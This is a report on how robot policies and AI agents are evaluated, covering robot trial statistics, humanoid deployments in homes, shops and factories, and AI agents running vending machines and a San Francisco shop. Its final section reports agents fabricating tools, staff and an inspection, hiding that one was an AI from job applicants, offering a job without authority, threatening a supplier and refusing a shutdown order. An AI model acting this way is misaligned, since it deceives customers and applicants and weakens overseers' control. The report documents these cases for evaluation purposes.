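Badithela and colleagues call some of the Bradley-Terry rankings incorrect, which may be too strong. They judge policies by average progress, while most of the Bradley-Terry versions use preferences, and evaluators can reasonably prefer a policy that makes slightly less progress. The preference methods also had less data, because a scene can supply scores for several policies but only one preference. Still, a leaderboard that ranks five near-equal policies from first to fifth suggests differences that nobody has established.

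### The Toyota study

RoboArena's evaluators tried hundreds of instructions but rarely changed one thing at a time, so it is hard to tell from the results why one policy beats another. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), uses far fewer tasks and much tighter control to test whether a robot learns a task better if it has first trained on many others. The team trained "large behaviour models" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, mostly of people steering robots through tasks. On tasks in this training, it compared three policies: one trained only on the task, the large model without further training, and the large model after fine-tuning, or extra training on the task. On tasks new to the large model, it compared only the single-task policy and the fine-tuned model.

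The study ran 1,800 blind hardware trials, 50 for each combination of policy, task and condition. The team ran some trials under normal conditions and changed things such as the lighting or the positions of objects in others. Before each trial, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid image of the intended scene. Every policy ran once from each scene, in random order, before the evaluator set up the next one.

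Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. The team used the share of steps completed as a second measure alongside success. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the team's trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels, or about one in every set of 50.

The fine-tuned models beat the single-task policies overall, both on hardware and in simulation. On five long hardware tasks new to the large model, such as slicing an apple or installing a bicycle rotor, the fine-tuned model had a clearly higher success rate on two and completed clearly more steps on four. The single-task policy never succeeded in setting a breakfast table, and a large model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations for that task got further than the single-task policy trained on all of them. TRI's *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning*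 reports that the large model needs three to five times less data to learn new tasks in challenging settings.

Without fine-tuning, the large model was no better than the single-task policies on hardware, even on tasks in its training data. It was clearly worse in three of the eight combinations of task and condition. After the trials, the team found an error in how it had scaled the training data, so this result may understate what the model can do.

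The team made the tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. It regards the comparison between policies as the result. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often such a robot would succeed in a home kitchen. The study also tested only one trained copy of each policy. If Toyota retrained a policy, the new copy might do better or worse, and more trials of the old copy can't show by how much.

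### How many trials a comparison needs

Fifty trials per policy is a large number for this field. Among the papers in Abuelsamen's survey that state the number of trials per condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. If a policy succeeds in seven out of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 40% to 89%.

Suppose one policy truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the standard formula for the number of trials per policy is:

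n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Here the top of the fraction is 3.56 and the bottom is 0.01, so the evaluator needs 356 trials per policy, or 712 in total. At five minutes per trial, that takes about 60 hours of robot time. The number of trials needed per policy falls quickly as the difference grows, from about 1,470 to tell 60% from 65% to 82 to tell 60% from 80%.

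With 50 trials per policy, an evaluator would detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% only about 18% of the time. The Toyota design can therefore detect large differences, but if two policies appear indistinguishable on a task, 50 trials may have been too few to show a difference.

Comparing more policies requires more trials. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one such error is far above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the pairs, but each comparison then needs stronger evidence.

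### Stopping early

Many comparisons turn out to be lopsided, and an evaluator could save a lot of time by stopping as soon as the result is clear. But this makes an ordinary statistical test invalid, for the same reason that a developer can't extend a road test after a death: each look at the data is another chance to be wrong. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

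Sequential tests let evaluators check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate because the stopping rules account for those checks in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. After each pair of trials, the test uses only each policy's number of trials and successes. It assigns every possible combination of these counts to one of three decisions: stop and declare the new policy better, stop and declare the old one better, or continue.

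These boundaries are hard to set. If they are easy to cross early on, clear-cut comparisons end quickly, but less of the allowed error is left for close comparisons that may need more trials. STEP sets them so that, if the new policy is no better, the chance of ever declaring it better stays within the error rate, whatever the two success rates are. If the trials run out before the results cross a boundary, the comparison is inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues found that STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

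STEP works only with success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, which can also use partial credit, such as six steps completed out of eight. The test tracks the money of an imaginary bettor who starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction ξ of the current total on the new policy before each pair of trials. If the new policy scores r₁ and the old one r₀, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). If the new policy is no better, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 dollars and conclude, with a 5% error rate, that the new policy is better. A bettor who always stakes half the money passes 20 dollars after eight straight pairs in which the new policy succeeds and the old one fails.

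Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalyzed the results from Toyota's five long hardware tasks as if they had arrived one at a time. The table shows how many trials of each policy were needed for the test to reach a decision, with a maximum of 50.

| Task | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set a breakfast table | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Slice an apple | No verdict | 29 |
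| Clean up litter | No verdict | 36 |
| Install a bicycle rotor | No verdict | No verdict |
| Total for both policies | 376 | 286 |

The original design took 500 trials, so STEP would have saved 25% of them and N-SCORE 43%. STEP's entire saving comes from the two easiest comparisons. Partial credit also changes the question, because it shows that the fine-tuned model gets further with slicing an apple, not that it finishes more often. Toyota has since published the outcome of every trial in *Data from* (2026), so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

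To compare larger groups of policies, Badithela and colleagues combine N-SCORE with a method for reusing the allowed error. Once the test settles a pair, that pair's share of the allowed error passes to the pairs still undecided, and the next trials tend to go to the policies in those pairs. For four RoboArena policies, this took about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. All these tests assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, so a gripper that works loose halfway through can still invalidate the result.

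### Whether simulation predicts real results

A simulated trial costs almost nothing, and Toyota ran more than 47,000 of them. Simulated trials can replace hardware trials only if the policies that do well in simulation also do well on a real robot. Researchers often measure this with the correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

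Badithela and colleagues report two very different correlations between video world models and reality. These models are neural networks that generate the video a robot's cameras would record if the robot made certain movements. The correlation was 0.05 for six of the RoboArena policies. It was 0.89 for policies that fold a towel, after the researchers had trained the world model further on recordings of a robot handling objects freely.

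The low figure is weak evidence of poor prediction, because with only six policies a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The six policies also performed similarly on real robots, so any method would struggle to rank them. The high figure applies to a single task and a world model that the researchers had tuned for the purpose. Even with those good predictions, a full ranking of the towel-folding policies took 195 hardware trials, compared with 204 without the world model. AnyRank uses simulation only to plan the real trials, so a bad simulation can waste time but doesn't make a wrong ranking more likely.

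Success rates in simulation can differ greatly from those on real hardware. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 real trials of the same task. A team that relied on the simulator would probably have discarded the policy. Contact between objects is particularly hard to simulate. One set of two-handed grasps succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and about half as often in another, where the researchers had set the friction lower.

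In the main comparison, the fine-tuned models came out ahead in Toyota's simulator, as they did on hardware. The simulated results were less accurate for the large model without fine-tuning, which matched the single-task policies in simulation but did worse than them on hardware under normal conditions. The choice of tasks may explain part of this discrepancy, since the simulated comparison covered 16 tasks and the real one only three.

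Every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation at two tasks: turning a mug the right way up and putting a kiwi in the centre of a table. In the mug task, the simulator ended each attempt after a fixed time, while the human evaluators let the robot continue. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real trials, the success rate dropped to a level similar to that in simulation. The team has not yet explained the difference in the kiwi task.

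Simulation therefore seems useful for planning which real trials to run first, but it can't establish which policy is better when they are a few points apart. It also isn't safe to reject a policy because of a poor simulated score without trying it on hardware.

### What supervised trials show about harm

A person supervises the robot in all the hardware trials above. RoboArena also screens each new policy before it joins the pool. A specially trained evaluator tries the policy on a few tasks, ready to step in if it might damage the robot, and only policies that pass go to the other evaluators. This precaution is sensible, but it removes some of the most dangerous behaviour from the data.

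The scores are also a poor measure of harm. A policy that knocks over a glass while finishing its task can still get full marks for progress. According to an automated report that Atreya and colleagues generated from the evaluators' comments, the strongest policy in RoboArena kept moving when an evaluator told it to do "absolutely nothing". That could injure someone reaching into the robot's workspace, but the policy would lose at most one comparison in the ranking.

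Even if evaluators recorded every injury and breakage, controlled trials would be too few to show that harm is rare. By the zero-event rule, 50 harmless trials rule out only a harm rate above 6% per trial, and a comparison that stops after 12 trials rules out even less. If all 4,284 RoboArena trials had been harmless, they would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,400, and that limit applies to seven different policies pooled together. A household robot that attempts 100 tasks a day could stay below that rate and still cause harm about every two weeks. Controlled trials can help a developer choose which policy to put in such a robot, but longer trials in real homes and shops are needed to assess its safety without a supervisor.

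## Trial deployments of robots in homes, shops and factories

In 2026 several companies put robots to work in homes, a shop and factories, and published figures on how the robots performed. These trials are closer to everyday use than laboratory comparisons, but the companies chose the sites, did most of the counting and decided what to publish.

### Figure's test in 30 homes

Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, released a robot policy called Helix 2.5 in September 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test it, and posted four hours of video. Figure wanted to find out whether a robot could work in a home where nobody had collected training data. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*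 (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, which retells Figure's own account, the robot had to complete every part of a job to pass a trial. For the toys, it had to put away all 13 to 15. For the towels, it had to fold them completely and place them in a basket. For the bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the quilt into the top third and leave everything flat. There was no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the policy for each job and a new starting arrangement for each trial. It also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for these jobs.

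A robot scores lower on whole tasks than on the individual movements that make them up. If a robot puts away each toy with 96% reliability, and one failure doesn't affect the next, it clears all 14 toys only 56% of the time. A family that asked for this job every day would find at least one toy still on the floor about three times a week.

Figure also tested a policy with the same hardware, design and task data, but without the first stage of training on Index, the company's large dataset of human behaviour. It succeeded in 9% of trials. This comparison is more convincing than the 56% success rate alone because both policies faced the same rules, any unusually easy homes would have helped both, and 爱范儿 reports that the evaluation was blind. However, scoring whole tasks magnifies the gap. In the toy example, a 9% whole-task rate corresponds to 84% reliability per toy, which the extra training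 would have raised to 96%.

If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger because the trials took place in only 30 homes, and those in the same home (14 on average) shared its rooms and furniture.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", but it had trained the robot on all three jobs with data from other places. The test therefore shows that the robot can do a familiar job in an unfamiliar home, but not whether it can do a job it wasn't trained on. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model does not generalise at all. That claim is too strong if they mean new homes, but it may be right about new jobs.

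The videos give some idea of how fast the robot works and how it recovers from errors. In 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot takes about a minute and a half to tidy a room and more than five minutes to fold four towels. When it fails to grasp the last item in the room, it tries again from another angle. A person hands it the basket, and a full record would include this small piece of help. Even at a minute and a half each, 420 trials would take over ten hours, so four hours of video can only show some of them.

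### AgiBot's day in a Shanghai shop

AgiBot, a Chinese company, shipped more humanoid robots than any other in the first half of 2026. Six of its G2 robots worked in a Shanghai convenience store from 10 a.m. on November 2 until 10 a.m. the next day. The store stayed open to customers, and AgiBot streamed the shift live. The company also invited people to disrupt the robots, and according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), they put obstacles in the robots' way and shook a container while a robot was trying to pick up food.

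By AgiBot's count the robots completed 1,730 tasks. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Robot's job | Completed tasks | AgiBot's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | Pass |
| Fetching and delivering items | 369 | Pass |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 | Fail |
| Making coffee | 147 | Pass |
| Clearing tables | 128 | Fail |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Pass |

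Greetings and shelf patrols make up 55% of the total, and neither requires a robot to touch anything. The other four robots completed 770 tasks between them, about eight per robot per hour.

The number of completed tasks is also a poor guide to which robots passed. The shelf robot completed more than twice as many tasks as the hot-food robot, but AgiBot failed it for lacking initiative and not keeping up with the pace of the store. The cleaning robot failed because it left the shop. TechSpot reports that it strayed from its route after coming across a full trash can during the night.

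The robots that passed made mistakes too. The hot-food robot sometimes dropped corn cobs, and the delivery robot lost points for handing over a bottle of cola too roughly. The cleaning robot threw away a customer's food (新智元, *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸*, 2026). AgiBot's Ren Guanghui told reporters that, early on, some orders failed, others did not update, and robots got in each other's way (东方财富网, *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景*, 2026).

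It is unclear how much people helped the robots. 东方财富网 reports that the rules barred human demonstrations and manual debugging on site, and 新智元 describes a night shift with no human manager present. But TechSpot notes that AgiBot's account does not specify whether individual robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance. Technicians also told 新智元 that they had added timed patrols to the delivery robot, which they described as slacking off. If they did this during the shift, it was an intervention. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, asked how much of the work was really autonomous, but we cannot determine that from the published totals.

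AgiBot disclosed how many tasks its robots completed, but not the number of attempts or human takeovers. It probably could have reported both, since Ren told Gasgoo that the company tracked success rates, first-attempt success, human takeovers, recovery time and the share of time the system was available. A robot that made 147 coffees in 150 attempts is much more useful than one that needed 250, but the public count is the same for both.

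### Factory deployments

Factories are easier places for robots because the objects and movements repeat. In June 2026, eight G2 robots worked on a tablet-testing line at a Longcheer electronics factory in Nanchang, China. They took tablets off a conveyor belt, placed them in test machines and sorted them by result. Over six days they ran for more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, according to 上观新闻's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026).

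The accounts differ on the robots' output. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026) reports 17,625 units, while *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (紫牛新闻, 2026) reports 17,625 operations. The line runs four kinds of test, so 17,625 operations would cover only about 4,400 tablets if each tablet went through all four. Either way, a 99.99% success rate means one or two failures.

Soon after the broadcast began, a robot and a test machine lost communication, the machine's door did not close, and two tablets ended up stacked. A person had to separate them. Meanwhile the robot reported the fault, moved to other stations, and returned when the machine was working again, all within about two minutes. Trials should report faults in this way, giving the cause, the human help and the recovery.

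The factory's record over more than 100 days on the line is less favorable than the six-day success rate, but more informative. In that time, the factory found and fixed about 60 different problems. Some robots had bumped into each other after misreading their sensors, and others had lost commands or misjudged their position. The six-day success rate describes the line after those repairs, so a second factory could not expect the same rate in its first week. Longcheer's robotics manager said that each new job still requires extra training. He also said that when the robots stop, the dozens of people who work before and after them on the line all have to wait.

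Figure's best-known factory deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile by an investment research firm, describes daily ten-hour shifts over 11 months, in which robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. However, 1,250 hours is only 125 full shifts, enough to cover about half the working days in 11 months. The profile also doesn't report how often people stepped in. Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, describes a trial by the Chinese company Xiaomi with even less data. Two of its humanoids sorted parts for eight hours with no reported malfunctions, but Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted.

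### Epoch AI's assessment

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (February 2026) reviewed public evidence from multiple companies on 14 tasks and placed each task in one of five categories. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a remote operator, which rules out most of today's industrial robots.

| Category | Tasks |
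|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
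| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots do best where small errors don't matter or where the owner can arrange the site around them. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the environment is stable, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that it is more than 99% reliable. Homes change constantly, and few demonstrations test whether a skill carries over to new objects and rooms. Figure's test has since added evidence for tidying and folding, but a 56% success rate is far below what a customer would expect of a finished product.

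The most complete record in the review comes from DYNA Robotics. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions. In later commercial use, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months. 99% met the quality standard, and about 2,000 did not. Napkins and towels are simple and uniform, so these results are weak evidence of how well the robots would fold mixed clothes, but a laundry owner could use them to estimate costs.

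Some of the review's other judgements rest on weaker evidence. For robots in airports and hospitals, Rivière and Denain had no direct measurements and inferred high reliability because the deployments had lasted. But a deployment can also last because people keep stepping in when the robots fail. Loki Robotics, which the review also covers, may be an example. Its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts for over six months but needed remote operation in many unusual situations.

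### Counting attempts and interventions

Trials are only comparable if they report the same measures. Evaluators need the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and a separate success rate for each task, because a company can raise its overall average by adding easy tasks such as greetings. They also need the average operating time between interventions and the share of time under remote operation. A robot that needs a two-second correction every ten minutes is very different from one that a remote worker steers for half the shift.

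Trials should compare a robot's speed with that of a worker doing the same job to the same standard, and should count the time the robot spends on retries. According to Rivière and Denain, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. This matters at a busy counter but may not in an empty house. Trial reports should also describe how the robot recovers from failures.

Suppose a shop robot starts 100 tasks in an eight-hour shift. It finishes 70 alone. In another 20 it gets stuck, and a remote operator takes over for three minutes each time and finishes the job. The robot abandons the last ten, and a shop worker does them later in two minutes each. The same shift can produce two very different reports:

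| Measure | Omitting failures and interventions | Counting them |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 90 tasks completed | 70 alone, 20 with help, 10 abandoned |
| Success rate | 100% (90 of 90) | 70% without help (70 of 100) |
| Share of remote operation | Not reported | 12.5% (60 of 480 minutes) |
| Time between remote takeovers | Not reported | 21 minutes (420 ÷ 20) |
| Human labour | Not reported | 80 minutes |

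Every number in the first column is technically true, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the robot works alone. If a worker takes two minutes per task, doing all 100 tasks by hand would take 200 minutes. An owner who relied on the first column would expect the robot to save all 200 minutes, but it saves only 120, before counting charging, cleaning and repairs.

Fleet operators can also use the second column for planning. If each robot needs help 12.5% of the time, one remote operator could in theory support eight robots, but only if no two ever needed help at once. Robots in the same chain of shops may all get stuck on the same new packaging, much as Waymo's cars all requested help in the San Francisco blackout. Ren told reporters that wider use depends partly on how many robots each maintenance worker can support, so how often robots need help matters commercially as well as for safety.

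Four days before the shop trial, AGIBOT (2026) introduced Worken, the company's own measure of useful robot work. According to 东方财富网, Worken relates the number of acceptable deliveries to the time robots spent working autonomously. Counting only acceptable work is better than counting all completions. But if the calculation leaves out time under remote operation, a robot can score well while needing constant help. In the example above, it would score ten deliveries per autonomous hour whether the operator spent one hour on rescues or five. Worken would therefore need to be reported with the share of human help.

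### Physical harm

None of these trials ran long enough to measure the risk of injury. Six robots working for 24 hours provide 144 robot-hours. If nobody were injured in that time, the zero-event rule would rule out only rates above one injury per 48 robot-hours. Safety standards therefore require engineers to test for particular hazards directly.

Contact force is the hazard with the most detailed limits. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, includes guidance for robots that may touch people, based on an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The guidance distinguishes clamping, where a body part is trapped, from a brief blow, where the person can move away. For the chest, the limits are 140 newtons (about the weight of a 14 kg object) for clamping and 280 newtons for a blow. For the face, the clamping limit is 65 newtons, with no higher allowance for a blow. Engineers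 check that a robot stays within the limits by running it into an instrument with a spring and a force sensor. They also measure pressure, since a sharp edge can injure with little force.

The pressure limits come largely from experiments on pain in healthy adults, so they may be too high for a toddler or a frail person at home. The tests must also cover whatever the robot is holding, because even a gentle arm can burn someone if it is carrying hot coffee. Dropped objects are also a hazard. 东方财富网 reports that robots in an earlier convenience-store pilot kept smashing cold glass bottles because they could not grip the wet glass.

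A robot can pinch people between its own joints as well as against a wall. The standard ISO 13854 sets minimum gaps to prevent crushing, such as 25 mm for a finger and 100 mm for a hand. Engineers need to check these gaps across the robot's full range of movement. Where a smaller gap is unavoidable, they have to limit the clamping force and make sure someone can free a trapped person after the power goes off.

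Falls are the hardest problem for robots that walk. Cutting the power is the usual way to make an industrial arm safe, but a two-legged robot collapses without power. A fall would release about 530 joules from a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor. The limit for a blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules in the specification's simple spring model of the body. Only part of the robot's energy would reach a person underneath, but even 1% of it would exceed the limit.

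ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, was first published in 2014, before the current generation of humanoids. It requires manufacturers to address instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively to stay upright. Useful tests for such robots include pushing them, making them slip, cutting their power while they carry a load, and measuring how far from their feet they land. AgiBot's G2 moves on wheels, so its record in the shop is weak evidence about the risk from a walking robot.

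Batteries need their own tests because a damaged lithium-ion pack can catch fire. IEC 62133-2, a standard for portable lithium batteries, includes tests for short circuits, overcharging, crushing and drops. Passing them does not show that the pack will survive inside a heavy robot that falls down stairs, so the manufacturer should also drop the complete robot and inspect the battery afterwards.

Many workplaces avoid these hazards by keeping people away from the robots. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the most capable picking robots in Epoch AI's review, works in an area without people. According to TechSpot, South Korea has approved a trial in which 20 humanoids will share factory workspaces with workers, with an exemption from the usual rules on safety barriers and additional safeguards. That trial could provide some of the missing evidence if it records every contact, fall and emergency stop,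 along with the hours the robots work near people.

### Demonstrations or evidence

Sceptics can fairly call most of these trials demonstrations. AgiBot's shift in the shop concluded a series of product launches, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元“ AI WAVE”定档10月22日* (2026), and AgiBot itself decided which robots passed. Figure's test promoted a dataset central to the company's strategy. Companies also have little reason to publicise pilots that fail. The pilot with the broken bottles came to light in one sentence of an article about a more successful trial, without the name of the shop or the robot's maker.

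One defense of AgiBot's trial is that hardly anyone else has evidence from working sites. Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Gasgoo. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, while over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection. Laboratory tests on a thousand shelves could still miss a problem such as a full trash can blocking the robot's way at night. Neely also calls the trial more useful than most demonstrations because its failures are part of the record.

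The way a company runs a trial affects how much weight the results deserve. Figure's earlier film of a robot loading a dishwasher showed 61 actions in a row without human help, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, so the film may have shown the best of many takes. AgiBot announced the dates of its shop trial in advance and streamed it live, so it could not discard a bad day and film another. Figure went further in a different way in its home test, publishing the number of attempts and comparing two policies under the same rules.

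Failures that a company admits are generally more credible than successes it claims, because it gains little by inventing failures. It is therefore reasonable to accept that a G2 can wander out of a shop, but to doubt that it completed its 1,730 tasks without help. A shopkeeper considering such a robot would benefit from asking for the exception log, as Neely recommends, because it records how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

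## AI agents put in charge of vending machines and shops

AgiBot's robots did the physical work of a shop. In other trials, people do that work and an AI makes the business decisions. The AI is a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, set up as an agent, meaning it can use tools as well as write replies. An evaluator gives the agent some money, ways to contact suppliers and customers, and the goal of making a profit. The agent then runs a small business for weeks or months.

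When a customer writes or a reminder is due, software sends the model its instructions and the recent history. The model replies with a message to send or a command, such as changing a drink's price, and the software carries it out. A shop's full history soon exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the agent has to keep notes on things like its cash balance. Evaluators get a detailed written record of the agent's decisions and can use the bank balance as a simple measure of success.

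### Project Vend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known trial together with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose real goods to stock, set their prices and talked to real customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon's staff restocked the shelves. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

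The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it resumed them within days.

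On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing notes about an imaginary meeting in which security staff had told it that everything was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

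Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which weeks with a loss became rare. By then a great deal had changed.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Price quotes | Often given without research | Research on price and delivery required first |
| Purchase costs | Not always in view | Always in view |
| Payment | Through Venmo, a payment app | Links that collect money before the agent orders |
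| Management | One agent | A chief executive agent and a merchandise agent added |
| Sites | One office | Four machines in San Francisco, New York and London |
| Customers | Eager to win discounts | Tiring of asking for them |

Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective, and suspects that the business may have started making money in spite of its new chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash cut the number of discounts by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have judged it a success. Some nights Cash and Claudius sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash also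 ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a weak check on Claudius's mistakes.

People had to catch the remaining errors. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. After a dubious vote on what to name the chief executive, it announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse this. Customers outside an AI company might not have known about the onion law, or might have had no reason to mention it.

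### What Andon logged on seven machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines used six models and had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine. Staff read almost every customer conversation. The agents' reasoning, commands and messages to each other were too much to read, so Andon had other models scan them for misconduct. To save money, Andon gave these monitors only short, overlapping stretches of text, which often weren't enough to show whether a statement was true. It therefore occasionally gave longer stretches to a reasoning model as well.

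No agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's team. All of them were too eager to please. During a "happy hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 in store credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon calls this a $49,000 loss, which is three and a half times the combined sales of all seven machines, though the loss was in credit, not cash. In the same promotion, the agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later cancelled orders from the happy hour after someone asked whether it could afford them.

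Agents also lied, nearly always to satisfy someone who wanted an answer. One falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, described it in detail, and kept up the story when an Andon employee challenged it. Another made up a four-person pricing team with full names. A third summarized a fire and electrical inspection that had never taken place. This last case is the most worrying because someone could have relied on the summary.

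Some failures came from the software around the model. Slack showed the agent only users' names, so pranksters copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve each purchase.

The safety report gives no rates for any of this. False information appeared "from time to time", and there were "multiple cases" that looked like intentional deception. People tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site. Even two attempts a day on each of seven machines would make more than 400 a month, so Andon could probably have reported what share succeeded. Andon also saw no agent refuse maintenance or a shutdown, but the report doesn't include how often anyone attempted either, so it is hard to judge how much this finding means.

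About 25 Fortune journalists tested an Andon agent called Vendo ahead of the magazine's conference in June 2026. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one of them told Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and that Vendo refused. The refusal may have been appropriate, since an agent that any customer could switch off would be easy to sabotage. A useful test would have the operator give the order through the proper channel.

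The safety report and Project Vend aren't fully independent evidence either. One agent in the report tried to license algorithms from MIT on behalf of "Vendings and Stuff", the name of Claudius's business, so the two accounts probably describe some of the same events.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon moved from office vending machines to a shop with employees. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

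daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon's launch post, reports that Luna did not tell some applicants it was an AI when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. The agent pursued its goal sensibly enough, but it disadvantaged people who were deciding whether to take a job. A test with actors as applicants could have revealed the same behaviour, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

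TechStory (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day and had to send them an emergency email. It also reports that Luna selected Afghanistan from a menu while hiring a painter. KTVU reported that Luna also placed large, unnecessary orders.

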